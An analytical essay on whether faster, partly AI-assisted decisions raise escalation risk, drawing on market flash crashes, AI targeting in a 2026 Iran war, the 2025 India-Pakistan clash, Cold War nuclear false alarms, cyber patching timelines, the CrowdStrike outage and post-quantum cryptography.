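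Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), gave large language models a laboratory task previously used to study herding in people. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and chooses whether to buy or sell. The models relied more on their own clues than people had and were less inclined to follow the crowd, though they did follow it when told to maximise profit and when following was the rational choice. This is reassuring about one cause of herding, which is people copying each other against their better judgment. It is weaker evidence about what supervisors fear, which is that models will reach the same conclusion without copying each other because they read the same news and share the same training. Testing for that would require giving every trader the same clue.

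Both sides' evidence comes mostly from simulations and small samples. If firms use different models for different purposes, their errors may cancel out. But firms would struggle to prove this to a supervisor in advance, because their trades would look uncorrelated on ordinary days even if they would move together in a crisis.

### Why a market is not a battlefield

Writers on military AI often compare war with flash crashes. Paul Scharre's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) points out that stock exchanges can halt trading in a share, but battlefields have no equivalent. Brown, Gould and Hamilton explain that a halt works because the exchange imposes it on traders whether or not they agree, and no central authority can do the same to two armies at war. They propose that states agree by treaty on an escalation threshold that would automatically restrain AI on all sides, though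 they accept that an aggressor might find ways to stay below it.

Exchanges can also cancel trades after a crash. On the evening of 6 May 2010 they cancelled trades made at prices 60 per cent or more away from those at 2:40 p.m., so the investor who had sold Accenture shares for a cent each got them back. A government cannot reverse a strike on a radar, and if the radar was also watching for nuclear missiles, its owner is then less able to detect a nuclear attack.

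Prices recover after a flash crash because people can profit by buying underpriced shares. When Procter & Gamble's share price crashed, nothing had happened to its factories, and anyone who noticed could make money by buying. In war, destroying a series of launchers does not make it profitable for anyone to restore calm, although fear of what comes next may have some of the same effect.

Doubt about data looks less dangerous in a nuclear crisis than in a market. In 2010, many traders stopped trading at once because they could not tell whether their data were real, and this turned a sharp fall in prices into trades at one cent. Officials who reacted to a doubtful warning of attack in the same way would hold fire, which is the cautious choice for everyone. The only exception is a leader who believes that waiting would mean losing the country's nuclear forces, as launch on warning or a fast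 hunt for launchers might suggest.

That leader is like a depositor at Silicon Valley Bank, so bank runs are a better comparison here than flash crashes. Depositors withdrew their money because they expected others to, and each withdrawal gave the rest more reason to follow. Supervisors realized how little time they had only when most of it was gone. But officials could end the run by promising that everyone would be paid, and people believed them because the government could create the money. No outside power can credibly promise a frightened state that its missiles will survive. The nearest substitute is forces that clearly would survive, such as submarines at sea, which a state has to build years before the crisis.

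Markets have also had many crashes to learn from. The working group on the sterling flash crash saw it as one of a series, now occurring in a wider range of markets, and regulators have found something to adjust after each one. Within months of the 2010 crash, the SEC had approved a trial of trading pauses for single shares, and officials watched how they worked as about a dozen were triggered. Governments have not had a comparable series of small, harmless nuclear crises for testing rules.

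## Recent wars and past nuclear alarms

There is much less evidence on nuclear decisions than on markets, and it consists of a handful of wars and some false alarms. Three recent wars come closest to a test of indirect risk, because armies used some AI in them and at least one side had nuclear weapons. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of them, and no public evidence shows that the speed of the fighting changed a nuclear alert level.

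### How much of the speed in Iran came from AI

As a rough baseline, the American-led coalition attacked about 150 separate targets on the first day of the 1991 Gulf War, according to David Deptula, an air force officer who helped plan the campaign. On the first day of the war in Iran, 28 February 2026, the count passed 1,000, partly because bombs, drones and satellites had improved over the intervening thirty-five years.

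*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count that averages about 340 targets a day over the first 38 days, a third of the first day's figure. According to O'Connor, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, had reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. Faster planning could not help once the Americans were short of targets.

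Maven, the campaign's targeting software, did several jobs that staff officers used to do on separate screens. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained that it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then picked the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed a route and a weapon. Since late 2024 Maven had also included Claude, an Anthropic language model. Commanders could ask Claude for lists of radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance, and get a new list within minutes of the latest damage reports. By September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

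Cooper said that AI let his planners do hours or days of work in seconds, according to Defense One (2026). He was praising his own command's tools, and Stanley was speaking at a conference run by Palantir, so neither is neutral. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who had less reason to exaggerate, told Bloomberg that Maven had cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

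It is less clear how many of the targets AI found. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But former officials quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said that thousands of analysts build such lists from satellite photographs long before a war begins. Both accounts can be true if the software mostly took sites that people had already recorded, ranked them and matched them to weapons. In that case AI clearly sped up the planning, but nobody outside the Pentagon can say how many fewer strikes there would have been without it.

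### The school at Minab

On the first day, two American cruise missiles hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The building had once been part of a neighbouring military base, but a fence put up sometime between 2013 and 2016 separated the two. American records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility.

Published explanations of the error differ. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. The Los Angeles Times, as cited by The Decoder, reported that investigators found an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but colleagues missed the note, partly because the military's databases did not share data. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the site and that some of Cooper's staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in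 preventing civilian deaths, whose team had lost staff, never reviewed the site.

One explanation, reported by CNN, is that commanders bypassed database warnings that their intelligence was badly out of date. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Cooper's headquarters received the investigators' report in April but had not released it months later. The Pentagon had published nothing by late November.

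In these accounts, an old human mistake passed through a fast process without anyone stopping to check it. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that if AI merely copies what militaries already do, "it can speed up that type of error". Haste can do the same damage without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed sailors.

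The Minab case is fairly good evidence that decisions can get worse in an accelerated domain. It involved no coupled system, since the people who made the mistake were using the software themselves. But it makes one route to escalation described in theory more concrete, because a targeting database that omitted a fence for ten years could also omit the fact that a radar serves a nuclear force.

### Nuclear signals during the Iran war

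Iran had no nuclear forces, so any effect on nuclear decision time would have had to occur in the United States, in Israel, or in a nuclear-armed state watching from outside. The most alarming exchange came on 21 March, as the war entered its fourth week. Hours after an attack on Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, Iranian missiles got past Israel's defences and struck Dimona and Arad, the towns nearest Israel's nuclear research centre (Fortune, 2026). Historians generally believe that Israel made the material for its undeclared nuclear weapons at that centre. The International Atomic Energy Agency had no indication of damage to the centre and no reports of abnormal radiation, according to L'Orient Today (2026).

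Israel did not publicly threaten a nuclear reply, but this is weak evidence of calm because Israel never discusses its nuclear forces. The exchange also moved at an ordinary pace, with one side hitting a nuclear site and the other responding in kind later the same day.

The Americans came closer to a nuclear signal. On 7 April President Trump wrote that a "whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran reached a deal and reopened the Strait of Hormuz. Vice President JD Vance said American forces had tools they "so far haven't decided to use". An account linked to former vice president Kamala Harris took this as a hint at nuclear weapons, and the White House denied it with an insult (Naharnet, *White House denies considering nuclear strikes on Iran*). Trump announced a two-week ceasefire the same day. On 23 April he ruled out nuclear use and said no one should ever be allowed to use a nuclear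 weapon (Davenport 2026, *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall*).

Trump set that deadline himself and then moved it. Nothing in the episode suggests that software or the pace of strikes forced him to act, and the threat came in the sixth week, long after the fastest day of strikes. The false intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo came closer to the danger that theorists describe, because it involved another nuclear power.

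### Four days between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought each other directly in May 2025, which makes their conflict the best test available. On 22 April, terrorists had killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir.

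The fighting lasted about 88 hours. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time, Pakistan fired conventional ballistic missiles at India for the first time, and both sides used attack drones. Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft on the first night. Fewer than 200 people seem to have died, many of them in shelling along the line that divides Kashmir.

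The conflict was rapid and intense compared with earlier crises between India and Pakistan, but for most of it the two sides exchanged strikes in daily rounds. Pakistan sent drones on the night of 7 May, and India replied the next morning against air defence radars, including one in Lahore. Much the same happened the following night. Leaders therefore had roughly half a day to consider each reply, far longer than the minutes a missile warning allows.

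The evidence that AI set this pace is thin. Saima Afzal, a researcher writing in Asia Times, reports that Indian officials credited a data-driven targeting system with about 94 per cent accuracy. The system combined live feeds from drones, radars and satellites with twenty years of stored intelligence. She argues that it shortened the time between detecting a target and striking it. She may be right, but the accuracy figure comes from one of the combatants and does not measure speed. Both governments could also have waited between rounds, however quickly their software worked.

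Confusion did more visible harm than haste. Pakistan publicly denied the drone attack of 7 May, so most Pakistanis saw India's reply the next morning as unprovoked. India said its reply matched the attack in kind and intensity, but many Pakistanis also thought that hitting Lahore and Karachi was out of proportion to drones over smaller Indian cities. A pause long enough to establish the facts would not have helped much, because one government was deliberately misreporting them.

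The May 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan involved fewer open nuclear threats than many of their past crises. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 former officials, officers and experts from both countries. She concluded that leaders escalated mainly on purpose and believed they could control the escalation. She also found that neither side saw much reason to use nuclear weapons first, though Indian and Pakistani interviewees differed on how weak that reason was. In her view, this confidence made leaders bolder with conventional weapons.

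Two episodes complicate that picture. On 8 May, Vance called the conflict in South Asia "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after Washington received what officials told CNN was "alarming intelligence", he telephoned Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation. It was morning in Washington and evening in South Asia, and the worst night of fighting had not yet begun. Nobody has published what the intelligence was. The Stimson Center suggests it concerned preparations to launch Pakistan's ballistic missiles, or possibly a change in the readiness of its nuclear weapons.

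The next morning Pakistani officials said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said that no such meeting was scheduled. The episode looks like a signal to Washington. Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, says in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that such signalling between India and Pakistan usually involves "rhetorical noise" rather than raised alert levels. If he is right, outsiders who count nuclear threats are not measuring nuclear readiness, which could also change unnoticed in a quiet crisis.

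Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. He may mean Nur Khan air base, which India struck on the last night of the fighting. The New York Times reported that the base is near the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The Indian air force denied rumours that India had also hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. The strike on Nur Khan is about as close as any recent event to the problem of entanglement, and Pakistan's leaders responded by accepting a ceasefire within a day. On 10 May, after diplomacy led by the United States, officers of the two armies used an existing hotline to agree to stop fighting.

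The ceasefire is evidence against any strong claim that fast conventional strikes tend to lead to nuclear use, but it is a weaker guide to the next crisis. According to War on the Rocks, India says it called "Pakistan's nuclear bluff", and it may threaten counterforce strikes in future. Pakistan says its missiles stopped India. One of McClafferty's interviewees called this mismatch among the most alarming features of the crisis, because each side may take more risks next time. Sahar Khan's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, published by APLN, applies the theorists' point about fears for survival to both countries, where AI has no part in launching nuclear weapons.

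### Attacks on Russian radars and bombers

Ukraine has deliberately attacked equipment belonging to Russia's nuclear forces. In May 2024 its drones hit a radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia, that gives early warning of ballistic missiles. A few days later they flew towards another near Orsk, more than 1,500 kilometres from Ukraine. American officials told the Washington Post they worried that Russia might conclude somebody was trying to weaken its nuclear deterrent. Neither radar faces north, where missiles from the United States would appear, so losing either would matter less than it might seem.

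On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at their bases. Its agents had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and parked the trucks near air bases as far away as Siberia, then launched the drones by remote control. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that about 20 had been hit and about 10 destroyed. Ukraine wanted to destroy the bombers because many had been firing conventional missiles at its cities, but some can also carry nuclear weapons.

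AI had a small part in the bomber attack. Ukraine's security service said that AI helped drones that lost their radio link continue along a planned route. But President Zelensky said the operation had taken more than eighteen months to prepare. The strike surprised Russia because of its secrecy, and it provides almost no evidence of what happens when AI speeds up a campaign.

Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons, and no public report shows a change in the alert level of its forces. After the attack on the bombers, Putin told Trump by phone that he would have to respond, and Russia then launched large conventional missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities. Russia showed this restraint even though its published doctrine already covered such cases. Since 2020, the doctrine had allowed for possible nuclear use after an attack on critical sites whose loss would disrupt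 a nuclear response.

Russia revised that doctrine on 19 November 2024, between the two sets of attacks. The 2020 text had allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state. The new text allows one if the attack critically threatens sovereignty or territorial integrity. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, and it allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable information that aircraft, missiles or drones are crossing its border in large numbers.

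The evidence suggests that Russia lowered its nuclear threshold more because of Western weapons than because of the strikes on its radars. Putin had announced most of the changes in September, when Ukraine was asking for permission to fire Western missiles deep into Russia, and he signed the decree two days after news broke that Washington had agreed. Russian officials presented the revision as a message to Ukraine's backers. Ukraine immediately used Western missiles against Russian territory. Despite the lower threshold in its doctrine, Russia responded by firing a new ballistic missile with conventional warheads at the city of Dnipro.

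The clause about mass launches still matters for indirect risk because it lets a warning about conventional weapons start a nuclear decision. AI makes it easier to plan and repeat the large waves of drones and cruise missiles that could trigger such a warning. The drones that hit the bombers would not have met the clause's terms, since they took off from trucks inside Russia and did not cross the border in flight.

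Nuclear threats and alert levels did not match in this war either. In February 2022, three days into the invasion of Ukraine, Putin publicly ordered his deterrent forces into a "special mode of combat duty", but American officials said they saw no significant change in what those forces were doing.

| War | Did fighting get faster? | Did AI cause it? | Did nuclear behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|
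| Iran, 2026 | Yes, above all on the first day | In part, by speeding up planning | An ambiguous American threat, withdrawn the same day |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | Yes, compared with earlier crises | Little evidence | Few open threats; unexplained American alarm on 9 May |
| Strikes on Russian radars and bombers, 2024–25 | No clear sign | Minor role in guiding some drones | Doctrine revised, mainly over Western missiles; no known change in alert |

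### What officers said in 2026

Senior officers have been more worried than this record alone would justify. At the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence conference in Singapore in May 2026, Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria of Pakistan warned that AI could create a fog in which a person "can't evaluate the situation fast enough". He expected people to act irrationally and take extreme actions as a result. General Onno Eichelsheim, the Dutch chief of defence, called AI "a huge risk in escalation" and added that armies would use it anyway. The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat* describes a panel on strategic stability that spent most of its time on AI.

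Zakria's warning deserves attention because he commands the Army Rocket Force, which Pakistan set up after the 2025 conflict to control conventional missiles, and he would be among those deciding under pressure in a new war. He also has a reason to alarm India and its friends, since an opponent that might act irrationally is more frightening. Pakistan's leaders did not behave in 2025 as he now predicts, although the drones and missiles they faced took longer to arrive than those he has in mind.

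Iran's ambassador to the United Nations had an obvious interest when he told the Security Council in November that new technology was raising the risk of escalation and miscalculation, since his country was at war with the states using it. Steven Feldstein, a former American official and a more detached witness, told O'Connor that officers have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review each target, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. His remarks support the claim that AI hurries the people who use it. None of these speakers described a case in which AI had hurried a nuclear decision, so their testimony is best taken as a forecast by people who know the work.

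### False alarms from 1979 to 1995

The nuclear alarms of the late Cold War and the years after it are the only public record of officers facing a possible nuclear attack with minutes to decide. None of them happened during a conventional war between the nuclear powers.

| Alarm | Politics at the time | Time available | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American warning centre, 9 November 1979 | Five days after Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran | Officers needed about six minutes to check | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
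| American warning computers, 3 and 6 June 1980 | Five months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Three to seven minutes for a president, by one account | Nonsensical numbers, and sensors that showed nothing |
| Soviet satellites, 26 September 1983 | Weeks after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner | A few minutes for the duty officer | His judgment, then silence from ground radars |
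| NATO exercise Able Archer, November 1983 | New American missiles about to reach West Germany | Days | The exercise ended and an American general kept his forces calm |
| Norwegian research rocket, 25 January 1995 | Fairly friendly relations | Around ten minutes at most | Radar showed the rocket heading away from Russia |

In 1979 somebody ran a training scenario on computers connected to the live warning system, and screens at several American headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off, and the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and found that none had detected a launch. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later wrote to President Carter to complain about the danger.

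A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the 1980 alarms. It inserted the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles, so displays jumped between 2 missiles, 200 or more, and none. Bomber crews started their engines. Robert Gates, who later headed the CIA, wrote in his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996) that an aide phoned Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in the middle of the night to report 220 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the president when the aide phoned again to say it was a false alarm. Accounts differ on whether these calls took place in 1979 or 1980.

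In September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarms. Petrov told David Hoffman of the Washington Post that he had put the odds of a real attack at about fifty-fifty. He reported a malfunction, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and partly because he did not trust the new system. Ground radars then detected no missiles.

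Norway had told Russia in advance about the 1995 rocket, which was meant to study the northern lights, but the notice never reached the radar crews. To them, the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

Political tension did not decide how far each alarm went. The alarm in the tense autumn of 1983 stopped with a lieutenant colonel, while the one in the friendlier conditions of 1995 reached the president. Two cases prove little, but they are a reason not to assume that a crisis makes officers believe their screens. Technical checks were decisive in 1979, 1980 and 1995, and officers had just enough time to make them.

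A fast conventional war would weaken some of these safeguards more than others. Officers could still check a second set of sensors unless the opponent had already hit them, as Ukraine hit the radar at Armavir. The reasoning that helped Petrov would be weakened more. In peacetime, five missiles made no sense as the start of a nuclear war, but during a conventional war an officer might well see them as a limited strike. The notice of a research launch that went astray in a quiet January would have been even less likely to reach the right people among hundreds of reports a day.

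### Able Archer and the VRYAN computer

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet forces reacted more strongly than usual and put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air force in Europe, noticed the activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response. He did not know then how frightened the Soviets might be.

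Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. A board of presidential advisers concluded in 1990 that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". But Simon Miles, who worked in the archives of former Warsaw Pact states for *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), found no sign that Soviet leaders had expected an attack. The military alert seems to have been real. The dispute is over whether it reflected fear at the top or routine caution by commanders, which is also the question that matters most for a theory about leaders' decisions.

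The board's report also describes a computer program that is the nearest historical precedent for software's indirect influence. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The operation was known as RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian words for such an attack. Officers abroad had to watch for signs such as lights on late in defence ministries and unusual blood drives.

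At home, the KGB fed tens of thousands of weighted military, economic and political indicators into a computer model that scored Soviet strength against a fixed score of 100 for the United States. Soviet analysts thought their country was safe from a first strike at 60 or more and preferred 70. By 1984 the score had dropped to 45. The program could not launch anything and had no connection to the warning satellites, but it gave leaders a score that indicated they were becoming vulnerable. According to the theory of pre-emption, believing this makes a first strike look more attractive.

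KGB officers abroad and their superiors in Moscow both made the problem worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that he and his colleagues sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow took the reports as confirmation and asked for more. A modern decision-support system could fail in the same way if analysts learned which inputs their superiors wanted to see.

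VRYAN supports only part of the argument about speed. It shows that software outside the nuclear forces can add to the fears of the people who control them. But it worked over months and years and did not shorten any deadline, and the Soviet leadership did not respond to the number by striking first. If Miles is right about 1983, the leaders may not have taken it very seriously.

### Few cases and closed files

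The peaceful outcomes of these five alarms are weak evidence that such alarms are safe. If each had carried a 45 per cent chance of ending in a launch, all five would still have ended peacefully about one time in twenty. Statisticians usually rule out a level of risk only if it would make the observed result less likely than that. Taken alone, the five outcomes therefore exclude only the view that such alarms lead to war about half the time or more.

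The recent wars are stronger evidence against the theory that fast conventional wars between nuclear powers usually lead to nuclear use or a raised nuclear alert than against the theory that they occasionally do. Suppose one analyst puts the chance at 80 per cent and another at 10 per cent. If neither happened in May 2025, the first analyst gave that result a probability of 20 per cent and the second 90 per cent, so the evidence favours the second by 4.5 to 1. Counting Iran and the Ukrainian strikes as equally good tests would raise this to about 90 to 1, but they were much worse tests, because Iran had no nuclear forces it could fear losing and Ukraine spent a year and a half preparing its attack on the bombers. Even the 2025 result depends on an alert level that only a few governments know.

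Another gap in the evidence is harder to fill with more cases. Horowitz and colleagues note that accidents have raised tensions between states many times, but that there is no known accidental war. Every crisis that researchers can study ended without nuclear war, so they cannot compare these crises with any that ended in one. They may know that Petrov had a second sensor to wait for, a suspicious number of missiles and a distrust of his equipment, but they cannot tell which of these was essential.

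Secrecy also distorts the sample. Petrov's story became widely known only in the 1990s, and the board's report on Able Archer stayed classified until 2015, 32 years after the exercise. If the American government takes as long to release the intelligence that prompted Vance's call to Modi, historians will not learn what alarmed American officials in May 2025 until 2057.

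## Cyber operations and the systems that depend on software

Nuclear alarms are rare and mostly secret, but criminals and spies attack computers every day, and security companies publish figures on these attacks. The figures give a fair idea of how long the people who run hospitals, power grids, payment systems and government networks have to react. They seldom show whether AI determined how fast the attacks moved.

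A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the owner did not mean to allow. An *exploit* is a program or technique that uses the flaw, and a *patch* is a change to the software that removes it. Software makers often publish a flaw and its patch together, so attackers and defenders learn of the flaw at the same time.

The time budget for a nuclear warning can also be applied to a software flaw. The deadline is the first attack that uses the flaw against a particular organisation. Before then, its staff have to hear about the flaw, find the affected machines, test the patch and install it.

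### The race between exploits and patches

Google's researchers measure the gap between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means the first attack came before the patch was released.

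An average like this can mislead. Suppose attackers first use each of nine flaws five days after its patch, and a tenth 115 days before its patch. The mean is −7 days, even though defenders had five days to apply the patch for nine of the ten flaws. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found that in 2025 attackers had used about 29 per cent of them on or before the day they were published, up from about 24 per cent in 2024. Most published flaws never turn up in an attack, so operators also have to guess which ones attackers will use.

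Defenders got slower over roughly the same period. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports the latest results of a yearly study of data breaches by Verizon, the telecoms company. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations had fully patched only 26 per cent of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38 per cent a year earlier.

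Verizon's researchers blame the number of flaws, writing that there are often "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time" (quoted in CyberScoop). The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly published serious flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 the year before. A queueing model would predict this shortage of time when more flaws arrive and the number of technicians does not rise.

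Little of this was due to AI. Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reviewed the cases that Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025 and concluded that most break-ins still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. The median time between one criminal group breaking into a network and handing it over to a second fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the change to closer cooperation, since the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Meanwhile, the median time that intruders went unnoticed rose from 11 days to 14, so attackers and defenders are both still often slow.

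In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned about attacks using the newest AI models and gave the timeline as "not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies said that hospitals, water plants and similar organisations had a few months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of these companies sell AI or protection from it, unlike the intelligence agencies.

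### Equipment that cannot stop for a patch

An office can restart its computers overnight, but a turbine, a chemical plant or a hospital scanner may have to run for months between planned stops, and its manufacturer may have to approve any software change.

| | Office computers | Industrial equipment |
|---|---|---|
| First attack on an exploited flaw | On average, a week before the patch (2025) | Similar if attackers can reach it online; later or never if it is well isolated |
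| Testing a patch | Hours or days, on a few spare machines | Often weeks, sometimes with the manufacturer |
| Next chance to install | Any night | The next planned stop; nuclear reactors typically refuel every 18 to 24 months |
| Time until the fix is in place | Median of 43 days across all of Verizon's organisations | Nine to twelve months on average, if the fix must wait for refuelling |

The last entry assumes that patches appear at random times between stops. Many patches do not have to wait for the next stop, because engineers can often switch to backup equipment and patch one unit at a time. American rules for the power grid allow for cases where they cannot. A utility has 35 days to assess a new security patch and another 35 to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk another way, such as cutting the equipment off from other networks.

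Faster attacks can also lead a careful manager to skip testing patches. Suppose a patch has a 1 per cent chance of disabling a hospital's pharmacy system, which would cause 100 units of harm, and a day of testing would halve that chance. Testing then prevents 0.5 units of harm on average, but it leaves the hospital exposed for a day to a break-in that would cause 500 units. If the chance of a break-in that day is 0.05 per cent, waiting adds 0.25 units of expected harm, and the manager should test. If faster attacks raise that chance to 0.3 per cent, waiting adds 1.5 units, and the manager should install the patch at once.

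A sensible decision can leave the hospital worse off. With these invented numbers, its expected loss rises from 0.75 units to 1, and it becomes twice as likely to disable its own pharmacy, even though no attacker has touched it.

When operators run out of time, they may have to choose between shutting a service down and running it exposed to attack. On 7 May 2021 an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American east coast, found a ransom demand shortly before 5 a.m. By about 6.10 the company had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline, because it could not rule out that the intruders would reach the controls. The pipeline restarted on 12 May, after thousands of petrol stations had run dry. Investigators later found no sign that the intruders had reached the controls. Managers might have kept the pipeline running if they had known this, but stopping it was reasonable given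 what they knew.

In June 2024, criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that tests blood for several London hospitals, which left doctors short of information. Staff could not match patients' blood at the usual speed, so they relied on type O, which is safe for most people, and the health service appealed for donors. Hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments. One hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. AI had no known part in either attack, and the two cases are evidence only of how operators act when an attack leaves them little time or information.

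### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software that watches computers for signs of intrusion. In 2024, customers could delay new versions of the program, but small files describing the latest threats went to every customer at once, several times a day. In its review, the company wrote that these files were meant to respond to changing threats "at operational speed".

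At 4.09 a.m. Greenwich time on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file for its security program. The file made the program try to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and because the program runs at the core of Windows, the computer crashed. An automatic check should have caught the error, but the check also had a bug. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers.

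The machines belonged disproportionately to airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services, because these organisations buy such protection. Many crashed computers could not receive a correction over the network, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Restoring 97 per cent of the machines took about six days. Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Jeffrey Tully and colleagues (2025) detected failures at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined. About a fifth of the failed services dealt directly with patients.

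The outage was a plain case of tight coupling. Hospital managers had no time to decide anything, because the file took effect as it arrived. CrowdStrike sent it everywhere at once because attackers in general move quickly, but it did not point to any particular attack that would have made a few hours' delay dangerous. The outage is good evidence that hasty defence can harm the systems that depend on it. It is weak evidence about AI, and also about hurried human judgment, because the hospitals lost their tools before anyone there had a choice to make.

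Fast defence has also worked. On the eve of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Microsoft detected new destructive software on Ukrainian computers and updated its antivirus program to recognise it within three hours. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing its files in stages. If it had done so in July 2024, starting with 1 per cent of machines, the fault might have hit about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. But a staged release leaves the other 99 per cent unprotected against a new threat for somewhat longer.

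### AI research on cryptography moves a deadline

Websites, banks and armies rely on *public-key cryptography*, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key and prove their identities. It depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly with ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could solve the ones in common use, so governments have been planning to move to *post-quantum* algorithms, which use different problems.

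The mathematician Michele Mosca gave a simple rule for when to start:

slack = years until the old algorithms fail − (years the data must stay secret + years needed to switch)

The calculation includes the secrecy term because an opponent can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose a hospital must keep medical records secret for five years, switching to new algorithms takes four, and the old algorithms will last twelve. The hospital has three years of slack. If researchers find a weakness that brings the failure forward to year seven, the hospital is already two years late, even though nothing has happened to its own computers.

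In 2026 AI companies found weaknesses of this general kind. The public record runs as follows:

- **June.** President Trump signed an executive order to speed up the American government's switch. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report a final deadline of 2035, with 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the order moved the final deadline from 2035 to 2030.
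- **28 July.** Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a cut-down version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.
- **30 November.** Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. It had no practical consequences for current systems, but it reduced the company's long-term confidence in them.
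- **2 December.** The NSA (the US National Security Agency) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, which did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged the most sensitive military and classified networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. Eight technology firms backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).
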